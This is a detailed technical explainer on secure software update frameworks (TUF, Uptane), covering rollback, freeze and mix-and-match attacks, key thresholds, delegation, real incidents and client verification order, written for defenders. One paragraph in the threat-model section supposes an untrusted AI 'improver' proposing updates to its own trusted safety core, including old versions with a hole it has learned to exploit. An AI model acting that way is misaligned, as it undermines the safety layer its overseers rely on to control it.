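# Secure software update frameworks: TUF, Uptane and rollback protection

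## What can go wrong when a device updates its software

A secure software update framework is a set of file formats, signing rules and checks that a device uses to decide whether to accept new software. The Update Framework (TUF), which researchers from two American universities and the Tor Project published in 2010, is a general-purpose design, and Uptane adapts it for vehicles. Both aim to keep devices safe when an attacker has broken into the server that distributes updates or stolen some of the keys used to sign them. An updater usually runs with unrestricted privileges, so an attacker who controls what it installs controls the machine.

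### What an update client does

The client is the program that fetches, checks and accepts updates, and the repository is the server that offers them. Much of the early research concerned package managers, the tools that install and update most of the software on a Linux machine. *Package Managers Still Vulnerable* (Samuel and Cappos, 2009) describes how they usually work. The client first downloads a small index file, which lists the names and hashes of other files on the repository. It then downloads any of those files that have changed since its last visit. These files give each package's version number, size, hash and the other packages it needs. To update a machine, the client looks for version numbers higher than the installed ones. To install something new, it picks the highest version on offer. It then downloads the packages and installs them.

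The descriptive files are called metadata, and TUF calls the update itself a target file. Every choice the client makes before the final download depends on metadata, so an attacker who can alter it can do a lot of harm without altering any packages.

Three tools protect software updates, and each proves less than people tend to assume. A hash is a short, fixed-length number computed from a file's bytes. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, so a match proves that the client has the exact file that was hashed, but not who hashed it.

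A publisher signs a file digitally with a private key, which it keeps secret. The client comes with the matching public key and uses it to check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone able to use the private key signed these exact bytes at some time, but not that they did so recently or would do so again today.

Signed metadata combines hashes and signatures. The publisher signs one index containing the hashes of all the other files, and that signature covers every file on the list, even if the files travel over an insecure connection. The index can also include information that a signature on a single file cannot, for example that version 8 is the newest, that these forty files belong together, or that the list expires on Friday.

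Some clients still neglect these checks. State-sponsored attackers broke into the hosting provider of Notepad++, a popular text editor, and sent selected users to servers with altered installers. *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State Sponsored* (WASOC, 2026), a Western Australian government advisory, attributes their success to weak verification in older versions of the editor. According to *Notepad++ Confirms Hackers Hijacked Update Infrastructure To Push Malware* (Harper, 2026), the hijacking began in June 2025 and continued, with stolen credentials, until 2 December.

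### Why one good signature is not enough

A client that checks the signature on every file can still be given an old file, because the old signature remains valid. The University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers*, which went online in July 2008, used the encryption library OpenSSL as its example. Debian Linux had once shipped a flawed version and had since fixed it, but the old package list still carried a valid signature, so anyone who had kept a copy could serve it. Package managers of the time would accept a list from the previous year even if they had seen a newer one the day before.

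The other weakness is dependence on a single trusted key. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) observed in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, which introduced TUF, that designers had historically built update systems that failed completely if one such key was compromised. Anyone who held the key and could answer a client's requests could install anything, and many systems gave developers no secure way to revoke the key even after discovering its theft.

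Several distinct attacks follow from these weaknesses. Take a networked door lock that runs version 7 of its software.

In a **rollback attack**, the attacker gets the client to accept a genuine version older than one it already knew of. For example, a smart lock receives version 5, which its maker signed correctly but which has a well-known vulnerability in the code that checks the PIN.

In a **freeze attack**, the attacker keeps replaying the current signed metadata so that the client does not learn of newer updates. The maker releases version 8 to fix a vulnerability, but the lock keeps receiving last month's list, on which version 7 is the newest. Samuel and Cappos grant that a cryptanalyst would call this the same attack as a replay of older files, but they name it separately because the remedy differs. A client can defeat rollback by refusing anything older than what it has already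 seen, but a frozen list passes that check, so the list needs an expiration date.

In a **mix-and-match attack**, the attacker sends a device a combination of files that were never on the repository at the same time. Suppose the lock's main program had a flaw in March and its radio driver had one in August, and the maker fixed each within days. The repository never offered both flawed files together, but an attacker who can pair the March program with the August driver gives the lock both flaws.

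A **fast-forward attack** uses rollback protection to block legitimate updates. An attacker who briefly controls a signing key issues metadata with the version number 4,000,000,000, and the device stores that number. When the maker later removes the attacker and publishes version 9, the device rejects it as out of date.

**Key compromise** means that an attacker can get files of their choice signed with a key, even without a copy of it. For example, an intruder on the lock maker's build server who adds doctored software to the automatic signing queue has compromised the key.

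The Update Framework's *Security* lists other attacks. In an endless data attack, the server answers a request with a stream of data that continues until it fills the client's disk or memory. In an extraneous dependencies attack, the attacker forges metadata to make the client install an unrelated package, preferably a vulnerable one, alongside the one the user wanted.

### Ten package managers in 2008

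Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008), in *A Look In the Mirror*, examined ten package managers: the eight most popular on Linux, the ports system used on BSD, and Stork, their own research tool. They assumed an attacker who could answer a client's requests and had copies of old files, but no signing key. All ten were vulnerable to freeze attacks and endless data attacks. Any further damage depended on what the distribution had signed.

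| Package manager | What carried a signature | What a malicious mirror could get installed |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman, ports, Slaktool | Nothing | Any file the attacker wrote |
| YUM, urpmi | Each package | Any outdated, flawed package, alongside whatever the user requested |
| Portage | A separate metadata file for each package version (not in common use) | Outdated packages from different dates, in any combination |
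| Stork | One file with hashes of all package metadata | Outdated packages from a single date, by freezing only |
| APT, APT-RPM, YaST | The index | Outdated packages from a single date, by replay or freezing |

Signing each package gives little protection by itself, as YUM, the package manager used by Red Hat and Fedora, shows. The repository metadata was unsigned, and YUM never compared it with the copy inside the signed package. An attacker could therefore declare that every package in the repository depended on one vulnerable package, and compromise almost every client that installed or updated anything.

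An attacker also has to be in a position to answer requests. This was easy to arrange because most distributions rely on mirrors, which are copies of the repository that volunteers host. Cappos and colleagues invented a company, Lockdown Hosting, and an administrator for it, leased a server for $200 a month, and applied to host mirrors for Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, CentOS and openSUSE. All five distributions accepted the server as an official mirror, and its visitors included military and government computers. Fedora also let mirror operators claim a range of internet addresses, which would have let an attacker target a particular organisation.

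The researchers used 13 days of requests to their CentOS mirror to calculate how many clients could have been compromised if 25 randomly chosen outdated package versions had been exploitable. They did not attack any of these clients. The count was around 900 if an attacker could mix versions from different dates, under 500 if the attacker had to present versions from a single past date, and zero with a signed index and protection against both replay and freezing. The study's headline figure, that an attacker could compromise 150 to 1,500 clients a week for about $50, came from this analysis.

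That figure is rough. Most package managers refuse to downgrade an installed package, so a replay only affects people installing a new one. The log did not separate new installs from updates, so the replay counts are too high. On the other hand, a real attacker would look for vulnerabilities in popular packages rather than pick 25 packages at random.

openSUSE (2008) replied within days that its own users were safe, since its package manager would not downgrade automatically and its metadata came from a central server, not from mirrors. The reply was about half right. Cappos and colleagues agreed that the central server gave significant protection against bad mirrors. But someone who intercepted the connection could still freeze a client, or feed an old list to a user installing a package for the first time, and a ban on downgrades helps with neither.

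Other distributions' safeguards also had gaps. Debian and Ubuntu served security fixes from a separate repository, but the client continued without it if it was unreachable, and popular tools for choosing a faster mirror removed it from the settings. Samuel and Cappos reported that by February 2009 YUM's developers had added support for a signed index, but the distributions that used YUM had not yet started signing one.

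### Two break-ins in August 2008

The attacker in that study had no keys, but a month after the findings became public, intruders came close to obtaining the keys of two large distributions.

In August 2008 an intruder got into Fedora's systems with an administrator's login key, which had no passphrase and had been copied from a computer outside the project. On 12 August the intruder built altered versions of two programs and finished installing them at 22:31 (Frields, 2009, *An update on the Fedora August 2008 intrusion*). One of them would have captured the passphrase of Fedora's package signing key the next time anyone signed a package. At 22:51 a scheduled task failed and sent the administrators a routine error message, which they began to investigate. Nobody had signed anything in those twenty minutes, and the investigators concluded that the intruder never obtained the passphrase.

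Fedora replaced the key anyway, and Frields (2008) warned in *Infrastructure report, 2008-08-22 UTC 1200* that the change might require action from the owner of every Fedora system. According to Samuel and colleagues, the project delivered the new key in a package signed with the old one. If the intruder had held the old key, they could have sent out their own replacement key the same way.

Red Hat's case was worse in one respect, because the intruder got a small number of tampered packages signed. According to Red Hat's *OpenSSH blacklist script* (2008), they contained OpenSSH, the standard program for remote login. Red Hat believed that the key was safe because it sat in custom hardware that would release it only to someone physically present. But the signatures were genuine, so any client would have accepted the packages. Red Hat had no way to tell clients to reject them, so it published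 corrected packages and a script that customers could run to check for the tampered ones. The company was confident that its own distribution channel had never carried them, and Red Hat's *CVE-2008-3844*, the public record of the flaw, notes no known copies elsewhere as of 27 August.

### The threat model behind TUF

Tor, the anonymity network, had meanwhile built its own updater, Thandy. A full installation of Tor had grown to five or more separate programs, and hardly anyone checked the signatures by hand. Even among people who downloaded the Mac bundles, the most careful group, only about 7 percent fetched the signature files. Mathewson, one of Tor's developers, described Thandy on Google's open-source blog. It was designed for an adversary who ran some of the mirrors and might also have broken into the main repository. Such an adversary could at worst block updates, and users would be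 able to notice.

Thandy interested Justin Cappos, and TUF is the second generation of Thandy. It splits signing authority among four roles with separate keys. Samuel, Mathewson, Cappos and Roger Dingledine set out the threat model in the 2010 paper. In their model, the attacker can answer the client's requests and compromise one or more trusted keys, either at once or over a period of years. The attacker succeeds if the client installs or keeps anything other than the newest version. An attacker who only blocks updates wants the client not to notice. They concede that an attacker who holds every key and can answer requests will defeat any update system.

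To resist this attacker, a client must verify the content of updates, or it will install malicious software. It must also verify their timeliness, or an attacker can freeze it on an old version. Finally, it must verify the repository state, meaning which files were on the repository together at a given time, or an attacker can mix and match files from different times. Samuel and colleagues surveyed the systems then in use and found that most protected content in some way, but none used signed files to establish timeliness. The systems either left timeliness unprotected or relied on a secure connection to the server, usually TLS (then known as SSL), which requires keeping a private key in the memory of an internet-facing machine.

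The paper briefly states two further assumptions. The first is the broad definition of key compromise given above, which applies because a client cannot distinguish an attacker who can get arbitrary files signed from one who has the key. At Red Hat, an attacker obtained signatures even though the hardware kept the key from being stolen. The second assumption is that a project's administrators manage their code securely. The paper calls the processes they use important for client safety but leaves them out of scope.

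That second assumption is reasonable for a software company defending itself against outsiders, but less obviously so for a system that helps write its own updates. Such a system might have a trusted core, which is a small safety layer that everything else relies on, and an improver, which is an untrusted component that proposes changes to the system, including the core. The core must accept some updates, or nobody could ever repair it. The improver may propose good updates, bad ones, or old ones with a security hole it has learned to exploit. TUF's guarantees are meant for a device facing a hacked repository and a few stolen keys, and the question is which of them still hold when the improver proposes an update to the trusted core itself.

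## Dividing signing authority among roles and keys

TUF has four signing roles (root, targets, snapshot and timestamp), and each signs its own metadata file. A client trusts a role's file only if it has signatures from a minimum number of that role's keys, called the threshold. An attacker who steals a key gains only part of the authority over what a device installs, and how much depends on which key it is.

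### What each role signs

The **targets** role lists the updates. For the door lock in the earlier examples, the people who hold the targets keys sign a file with the name, size and hash of each program the lock may install. They do not sign the programs themselves. The file can also include details such as which hardware a program fits, and TUF passes these to the lock's software without interpreting them.

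The **snapshot** role lists the current version number of every targets file on the repository. A small repository has only one targets file, but a large one can have thousands, because the targets role can delegate parts of its authority to other roles. The snapshot file specifies which versions belong together, which prevents mix-and-match attacks. The 2010 paper called the snapshot role the release role.

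The **timestamp** role signs a short file that identifies the newest snapshot file and expires soon, often within days. An automated process signs a fresh copy at regular intervals, even if nothing has changed. If a device can find only an expired copy, it may be missing updates, and it can report the problem.

The **root** role signs a file listing the keys and thresholds for all four roles, including its own. The lock must ship with a trusted copy of this file, since nothing it downloads later could prove that the first copy was genuine.

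Samuel and colleagues define a key's risk as the probability of its compromise multiplied by the damage that would follow. They concede that nobody can estimate either factor well, but the idea is enough to decide where to keep each key. The timestamp key signs so often that it has to be on a connected machine, where intruders are most likely to reach it, so The Update Framework (TUF) gives it the least authority. The root keys can do the most damage but rarely sign, so their holders can keep them offline. Under the TUF specification, every key should be offline except those of the timestamp role and of an optional role that signs lists of mirrors. If an attacker gets enough root keys to meet the signing threshold, clients have no way to verify replacement keys. The specification recommends assuming that the attacker has by then installed malware on the affected machines.

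The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives two main reasons for keeping the snapshot and timestamp files separate. Clients download the timestamp file at every check, so it should stay small, while the snapshot file grows with the number of targets files. Separate files also let people keep the snapshot key offline. But this is impractical for a repository that publishes many times a day, because a person would have to sign each snapshot. Samuel and colleagues accepted that some projects would automate the signing, and advised doing it on an internal machine that then pushes the signed files to the public server.

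### What an attacker can do with each set of keys

These divisions would achieve little if each role could authorise an update by itself. A TUF client accepts a program only if the targets file lists it, the snapshot file lists that targets file, and the timestamp file identifies that snapshot file. Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker can do with each combination of stolen keys. In each row below, the attacker can answer the client's requests and has enough keys to meet the threshold of each role named.

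| Roles the attacker controls | Malicious update | Freeze | Mix-and-match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until snapshot, targets or root metadata expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until targets or root metadata expires | Yes |
| Timestamp and targets | No | Until snapshot, targets or root metadata expires | No |
| Snapshot and targets | No | No | No |
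| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until root metadata expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the timestamp key alone, an attacker can keep signing new timestamp files that point to an old snapshot. The lock then misses version 8 until one of the other files expires, because the attacker cannot renew those. The snapshot key alone is useless, since a doctored snapshot file needs a timestamp file that identifies it. With both keys, the attacker can combine targets files from different dates, but all of them are genuine, so the lock gets no malware.

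An attacker who has only the targets keys fails for a similar reason. They can sign a list that includes malware, but no genuine snapshot file contains the hash of that list. To deliver a malicious update, an attacker therefore needs the timestamp, snapshot and targets keys together, or a threshold of root keys, which would let them name their own keys for the other three roles.

Expiry dates limit how long an attacker can freeze a client. Thomson Reuters (2026) publishes the status of one of its TUF repositories. On 9 June 2026, its snapshot file was valid until 18 June, its root file until 4 June 2027 and its targets file until a few days after that. An attacker with only the timestamp key could have frozen a client for nine days, and one who also had the snapshot key could have done so for almost a year. Online keys signed the timestamp and snapshot files, while root and targets each needed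 only one person's signature.

If one server signs timestamp and snapshot files automatically, an intruder there gets both roles at once, so the table rows that separate them no longer describe likely attacks. An attacker who has the targets keys and an upload account may not even need to break in, because an automated signer normally accepts any properly signed targets file that arrives through the usual publishing route and adds the other two signatures. In such a system, the targets keys are in effect the only barrier to malicious updates. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that automation can leave the targets role with essentially full responsibility for content.

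The table also assumes that the snapshot file contains the hash of each targets file, as it did in the 2010 design. These hashes made the snapshot file bulky on large repositories. *Mercury* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos, 2017) puts the metadata overhead of existing rollback protection at two to three times the size of an average package for each user. The current specification lets a repository omit the hashes and list only version numbers, provided it guarantees that each number refers to a single file. But if the genuine snapshot lists "targets, version 8" with no hash, an attacker who holds the targets keys and can answer requests can sign a different version 8 that will pass the specification's checks. The "No" for malicious updates in the targets row then becomes a "Yes". The specification's sample snapshot file lists its main targets file without a hash, so an implementer who wants the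 protection shown in the 2010 table should add the hashes.

### How much a threshold helps

Samuel and colleagues recommend a single key for the timestamp role and usually for snapshot, and thresholds for root and targets. Suppose an attacker compromises each of a role's n keys independently, with probability p over some period. The attacker controls the role on reaching t keys, and the probability of that is

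P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = t to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k keys out of n. Take 3 of 5 with p = 0.05. The chance of losing exactly three keys is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Four keys add 0.003% and five add almost nothing, for a total of about 0.12%. A single key would carry a risk of 5%.

A threshold must also be low enough that the owners can still sign after losing a key. The last column below assumes each key has an independent 5% chance of being lost.

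| Rule | Attacker can sign | Owners can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Samuel and colleagues suggest that small projects require, as a minimum, signatures from both of two keys (2 of 2). Compared with a single key, this cuts the risk of theft twentyfold but nearly doubles the risk of a lockout, so adding a third key while still requiring only two signatures is worthwhile.

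These figures assume that keys are compromised independently, which is hard to ensure. A 1% chance of an event that exposes all five keys together would raise the 0.12% to about 1.1%, and more keys would not bring that down. Samuel and colleagues warn that a small organisation with too many keys will probably store them together, making them as weak as one key. They recommend keeping each key on a separate system, encrypted with a different password. They also recommend using different types of key, generated with different software libraries, because a flawed generator can produce guessable keys for everyone who uses it. Their own implementation supported only one type of key and came with one library. The same reasoning applies to hardware tokens from a single maker, and to keyholders who share an office or an employer. Even keyholders with nothing else in common can approve a bad update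 if they all rely on the same misleading account of it.

### Delegation

The lock maker may buy its radio firmware from a supplier. A delegation lets the supplier sign that firmware without holding a targets key, which would count towards the approval of every file. The targets role signs the delegation, which names the supplier's keys, sets a threshold for them and limits them to certain file paths, such as everything under "radio/". The supplier can delegate further, but the client checks that a file lies within the permitted paths of every role in the chain. The supplier therefore cannot give a subcontractor authority it lacks itself, such as authority over the lock's main program.

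When a maker delegates radio files to a supplier, either of them can approve a radio file alone. If the maker lists the file itself, the client uses that entry without checking the supplier's metadata. Each delegation therefore adds another set of keys whose theft would endanger the files it covers.

Delegations can overlap, as when the maker also gives a contractor authority over all firmware, including the supplier's radio firmware, as a backup. The client checks delegations in the order the maker listed them and uses the first that has an entry for the file. If the supplier comes first but has no entry, the client moves on to the contractor. The maker can prevent this by marking the supplier's delegation as terminating, which makes the client stop there and report that the file does not exist. The order of the list therefore affects security, and carelessly moving a broad delegation above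 a narrow one can give the holder of the broad one control over files the maker did not mean to include.

A threshold does not let the maker require two different kinds of approval, because it treats all of a role's keys as interchangeable. If three developers and two security reviewers hold the five keys of a role with a threshold of two, two developers can approve a file that no reviewer has seen. *Artemis* (Moore, Kuppusamy and Cappos, 2023) proposes multi-role delegations, which require several roles, such as a file's developer and a security scanner, to sign the same statement about the file. One of its cases is node-ipc, a popular JavaScript package whose author published malicious versions in 2022 as a protest. A defence that trusts only the author's key could not have stopped this. Implementers should check that their chosen library supports multi-role delegations, because each entry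 in the current specification's delegation format names a single role.

### Protecting PyPI's users from a break-in at PyPI

Delegation is hardest to arrange on a community repository, where anyone can register a project. Developers register dozens of projects a day on PyPI, the main Python package repository, and each project needs a delegation to its developers' keys. New projects have to wait if administrators sign these delegations with an offline key, but letting the server sign them with an online key would allow an intruder to reassign any project to their own keys.

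Kuppusamy, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2016), in *Diplomat*, found a way to get most of the safety of offline keys without the wait. In their most secure arrangement, a client consults three roles in order:

- **Claimed projects**, with offline keys, delegates each project to its developers, who sign with offline keys of their own.
- **Rarely updated projects**, also with offline keys, covers packages that the administrators sign themselves.
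- **New projects**, with an online key, delegates to the developers of anything registered recently.

The delegations to the two offline roles are terminating, so an intruder with the online key can affect only projects that neither role covers. Every few weeks, the administrators move the new projects into the claimed list. A less strict "legacy" arrangement uses an online key for all projects whose developers do not sign. New releases of these projects appear at once, but an intruder with that key can alter them.

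*Diplomat* estimates the benefit using PyPI's request logs from 21 March to 19 April 2014, assuming that an attacker controlled the repository and all its online keys undetected for the whole month. It counts users as vulnerable if they downloaded even one package that the attacker could have altered. If the developers of the most popular 1% of projects (406 projects) had signed, 73% of users would have been protected. The share rises to 96% with the top 10% signing, and to over 99% under the most secure arrangement.

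These are calculations from a log, not results from a running system, and they assume that developers sign and that nobody steals their keys. But only 4% of PyPI's projects listed a signature at the time, and only 0.7% of users downloaded any. The study does establish that downloads were concentrated enough for a few hundred cooperative projects to cover most users, which makes adoption look much more feasible than if forty thousand projects had to be persuaded.

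### Thresholds that failed in code

A client enforces a threshold by checking that there are at least as many valid signatures as required. In 2026, developers fixed two TUF libraries that did this incorrectly.

In go-tuf, a Go implementation of TUF, the function that verifies a role's signatures did not check that the threshold, the number of valid signatures required, was above zero. A threshold of zero or less therefore always passed, even for a file with no signatures, according to OSV's vulnerability database entry *GHSA-fphv-w9fq-2525* (2026). To exploit this, an attacker had to get such a threshold into the metadata or wait for an administrator to set one by mistake. The flaw, CVE-2026-23992, affected versions from 2.0.0 until 2.3.1 fixed it, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-23992 Detail* (2026). TUF's specification may have contributed, because it requires version numbers to be greater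 than zero but states no minimum for thresholds.

The specification is clear that each key may count only once towards a threshold. AWS's library, tough, broke this rule for delegated roles by counting duplicate signatures. One holder of a delegated role's key could therefore meet the threshold alone by copying their own signature. OSV's *CVE-2026-6966* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity and gives version 0.22.0 as the fix.

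Accepting a signature from any one of five keys is less secure than relying on a single key. If each key independently has a 5% chance of compromise, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, more than four times the 5% chance with a single key.

Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2022) describes an earlier failure of this kind in go-tuf, which let an attacker who could insert public keys into a repository get clients to accept a change without the correct threshold of signatures. Tests for these failures are easy to write. They should check that a client rejects a threshold below one, a repeated signature counted toward the threshold, and a valid signature from a key that does not belong to the role.

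### What adoption has cost

Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, is an example of careful offline key use. Its clients get its services' keys through TUF. *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) lists npm, PyPI and Kubernetes among its users, so a great deal of software depends on its root role. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) described a plan for five community members from different companies and regions to create keys on hardware tokens during a live stream, publish the public keys where viewers could check them, and all sign the first root file.

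According to Sigstore's *root-signing*, any three of the five keyholders could then sign a new root. The same five hold the targets keys, to limit the number of offline key sets. Root keyholders can normally replace stolen targets keys, but if both roles use the same keys, a thief with three of them already controls root. Sigstore also instructs each keyholder to obtain a YubiKey, a particular brand of token, so a flaw in that product could affect every key. Otherwise, the keyholders' duties are modest. They complete a one-time setup and then, for each signing event, review the changes, sign them and submit the signature.

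PyPI has moved more slowly. Since at least 2014, its plan has had two parts, each set out in a PEP, a formal proposal for changing Python. PEP 458 has PyPI sign packages with online keys, and PEP 480 lets developers sign their own. According to *PEP 458*, the work was so large that Python's developers deferred it in early 2019 until they could find funding, which the Python Software Foundation then secured. They later accepted the proposal. In the official discussion of *PEP 458*, one participant compared it to Fedora, where the distribution signs packages and individual authors do not.

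Python's *PEP 480* states that the simpler model in PEP 458 does not protect users if someone breaks into PyPI, because the intruder can use the keys stored there to sign malicious packages. PEP 458 relies on online keys, which TUF's specification rules out for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. The protection that *Diplomat* measured requires PEP 480. In September 2022, VMware's *Implementing PEP 458 to Secure PyPI Downloads* still described PEP 458 as work to be done and PEP 480 as a later enhancement.

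Docker used TUF in its Content Trust feature, which let users check who had published a container, a program packaged with everything it needs to run. When *Diplomat* came out, Docker was one of three organisations already using the design it describes. Docker (2025) announced that it would begin to retire Content Trust, and Docker (2026) set the full shutdown for 8 December 2026. Fewer than 0.05% of downloads from Docker Hub, the company's public repository, were using Content Trust.

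Notary v1, the underlying server software, is no longer maintained, and other companies have dropped it. Newer tools, Sigstore's Cosign and a separate project called Notation, store signatures next to the container and need no extra server. Docker did not cite a break in TUF's security as a reason for moving away from Notary v1. Docker's implementation also had trouble replacing keys, because clients never refreshed the first signing certificate they received. When the oldest certificates for Docker's official images began to expire in August 2025, downloads were going to fail only for users who had turned on signature checking, so Docker told them to turn it off.

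The usage figure is weak evidence about what users would accept, because Content Trust was off by default. PyPI's optional signatures were also little used in 2014, and hardly any Tor users checked signatures by hand. An update system therefore has to run its checks by default, and somebody has to keep paying for its code and servers.

The replacements also offer narrower protection. A Cosign or Notation signature identifies a container's publisher but does not by itself show that the container is the newest version. Docker also suggests requesting containers by hash, which guarantees the same bytes every time, so users who keep requesting the same hash don't receive later security fixes.

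## Checking an update on the client, step by step

Signing roles and thresholds protect a device only if its client checks every file correctly and in the right order. The Update Framework specification sets out that order, and several client libraries have had security flaws because they skipped a step or performed one out of order.

The editors still revise the TUF specification. After the go-tuf threshold flaw described earlier, *Update TUF threshold information and editor details* (Cappos and Pühringer, 2026) added a minimum threshold of one. This edit, released in version 1.0.34 on 22 January 2026, did not change the client's steps. *Tool release metadata v1*, the update rules of the open-source project Morphir, already builds on version 1.0.36. In TUF's numbering scheme, a change in the last number means a compatible fix, so a client written for one of these versions should work with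 the others.

### The order of the checks

The door lock from the earlier examples starts by recording the time, which it uses for every expiry check in that update cycle. Otherwise, a file could expire during a slow download and make the update fail. The lock should also limit how long a cycle can run, or an attacker could send data very slowly to keep it checking expiry against an old time.

It then loads the root file it trusted last time, or the one from the factory if this is its first update. That file may have expired, which doesn't matter yet, because the lock is about to look for newer ones and accept them one version at a time. After that it downloads the timestamp file, the snapshot file, the targets file and finally the program. The lock makes these checks:

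| File | Signatures (against forgery) | Hash (against mix-and-match) | Version (against rollback) | Expiry (against freezing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Enough keys from both the old and the new root file | None | Exactly one higher than the trusted root file | Only the latest root file must be unexpired |
| Timestamp | Enough of the timestamp keys in the root file | None | Higher than the stored timestamp file, and the snapshot version it lists must not fall | Must be unexpired |
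| Snapshot | Enough of the snapshot keys in the root file | Must match the timestamp file, if that lists a hash | Must equal the number in the timestamp file, and no targets file it lists may fall in version or disappear | Must be unexpired |
| Targets | Enough of the targets keys in the root file | Must match the snapshot file, if that lists a hash | Must equal the number in the snapshot file | Must be unexpired |
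| Program | None of its own | Must match the targets file | None | None |

Every download also has a size limit, which stops endless data attacks. The targets file gives the program's size, but the lock has no way to look up the size of a root or timestamp file in advance, so its designers have to choose a limit. Morphir allows 64 KiB for each of those, 1 MiB for a snapshot file and 8 MiB for a targets file.

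The lock can check a snapshot or targets file's hash before its signatures. This is safe because the hash comes from a file the lock has already verified, and it quickly rules out bad data.

A TUF signature covers a standardised form of the metadata, not the file as transmitted, so harmless differences in layout don't invalidate it. Morphir's maintainers found a flaw in their own standard form. Software can store an é as one character or as an e followed by an accent, and Morphir converted both to the same form, so two files that differed only in this way shared a valid signature. An attacker with the snapshot and timestamp keys, but not the targets key, could have served targets text that differed from what the keyholders had signed. On 10 November 2026 the maintainers decided that clients must refuse any text that is not already in the standard encoding, though their own Rust client did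 not yet do so. Morphir's encoding also sorts some entries differently from the reference TUF libraries, so a signature made with one can fail when checked with the other. Most implementers would do better to keep the reference encoding.

If the main targets file doesn't list the program, the lock searches the delegated roles in order of priority. It skips roles it has already visited and stops after a fixed number, so an attacker cannot keep it searching forever. If it fails to download or verify a role's file, it must end the search instead of trying the next role. Otherwise an attacker could block the radio supplier's metadata to make the lock fall back on the contractor, whom the maker listed second.

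When a check fails, the client discards the file, ends the cycle and reports the reason to the application. TUF leaves the response to the application, but a failed cycle must never prevent the client from updating later.

### One client, four offers

Suppose the lock has stored timestamp 120, which lists snapshot 88, which lists targets 31. An attacker on the network has kept copies of older files but has no signing keys.

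The attacker sends timestamp 118. The signature is genuine and the file may not have expired, but 118 is lower than 120. The lock discards the file, reports a possible rollback attack and does not request a snapshot file.

The attacker then sends timestamp 120 repeatedly. The lock would receive the same file from an honest repository whenever nobody had signed anything new, so under the specification's steps it discards the copy and ends the cycle without an error. The version comparison comes before the timestamp's expiry check, so a lock that follows the steps exactly never reaches that check and can keep treating timestamp 120 as normal long after it has expired. Only the expiry of the root file, which the lock checks earlier in the cycle, would end the freeze. Elsewhere the specification forbids clients to trust an expired file, so it is clear enough that the lock should reject timestamp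 120 once it expires.

The early exit can also keep the lock on an old snapshot. If the attacker lets a new timestamp 121 through but blocks snapshot 89, which the timestamp lists, the lock saves timestamp 121 and reports a failed download. On its next attempt, it receives timestamp 121 again and stops without reporting an error, because the version numbers are equal. A safer client would discard the duplicate but continue with the remaining steps, using its stored timestamp file and checking that file's expiry date.

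Before the attacker can offer snapshot 88 with targets 30, the lock has to accept a timestamp. Suppose the maker has signed timestamp 121, with a later expiry date but still listing snapshot 88. The attacker passes on the timestamp and snapshot, then substitutes targets 30, which lists an older, vulnerable program. If the snapshot file includes a hash of the targets file, the lock rejects the substitute at once. If it includes only the version number, targets 30 passes the signature check because the maker did sign it, but the lock then rejects it because snapshot 88 lists version 31.

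An attacker who had stolen the timestamp and snapshot keys could instead sign a snapshot 89 that lists targets 30. All the hashes and signatures would be valid, but the lock would still reject snapshot 89 because its stored snapshot 88 lists targets 31, and the targets version number must not decrease. This protection depends entirely on the client's stored metadata, which must survive a restart. An attacker who can restore the disk to an old state can defeat it.

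If timestamp 121 is genuine and points to a new release, every check passes. Its version number is higher than 120, and it lists snapshot 89, which is higher than 88. Snapshot 89 matches its hash and lists targets 32. Targets 32 gives the size and hash of the new program. The lock downloads up to that many bytes, checks the hash and passes the program to its installer.

The numbers 31 and 32 count editions of the maker's list, not versions of the lock's software. If the maker signs a targets file numbered 32 that lists only version 6 of the software, a lock running version 7 will accept the file, because TUF does not interpret the programs it delivers. The maker can add the software's version number to the targets file as extra information, but the lock's own code then has to compare it with the installed version. TUF therefore stops an outsider from replaying old lists, but it doesn't stop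 the people who hold the targets keys from ordering a downgrade.

### How long a freeze can go unnoticed

At 14:43 UTC on 9 June 2026, the timestamp file in the Thomson Reuters repository mentioned earlier was due to expire about seven days later, at 14:43:02 on 16 June, and the snapshot file about nine days later, at 14:24:14 on 18 June.

An attacker who controls only the network can freeze the client's updates for seven days by recording that timestamp file and replaying it. An attacker who has also stolen the timestamp key can continue the freeze until the snapshot file expires, after 8 days, 23 hours and 41 minutes, which is less than two days longer.

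Those figures assume a client that checks the expiry date of its stored timestamp file. A client that exits early on a repeated timestamp would not detect the freeze until the root file expired on 4 June 2027. An attacker with no keys could therefore freeze that client's updates for about 360 days.

A client that checks for updates daily may discover an expired file up to a day late. In the worst case, the attacker records a file that the signer produced just before a security fix came out, and the freeze can last for that file's full lifetime.

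An attacker who can answer requests can also withhold a new root file, again without any keys. This is most useful when the maker has issued the file to revoke a stolen key, because a client that never receives it keeps trusting that key. A March 2026 draft change to the specification (The Update Framework, 2026) would have operators replace the timestamp keys every time they issue a root file. A client with the old root file would reject every timestamp file signed with the new key, and the last one it could accept would soon expire. On the Thomson Reuters dates, this would cut the time that a withheld root file could go unnoticed from almost a year to a week. The change would not help if the attacker had stolen the old timestamp key, because the client would still accept files signed with it.

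### Choosing expiry dates

A sensible lifetime for the timestamp file is the longest time a security fix could stay hidden without serious harm. The snapshot file's lifetime limits the damage if someone steals the timestamp key, and the targets file's lifetime limits it if someone steals the snapshot key as well. Morphir sets maximum lifetimes of 24 hours for the timestamp file, 7 days for snapshot, 30 days for targets and 366 days for root.

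| What the attacker controls | Longest freeze at Thomson Reuters, from 9 June 2026 | Longest freeze under Morphir's maximum lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 7 days | 24 hours |
| The network and the timestamp key | 9 days | 7 days |
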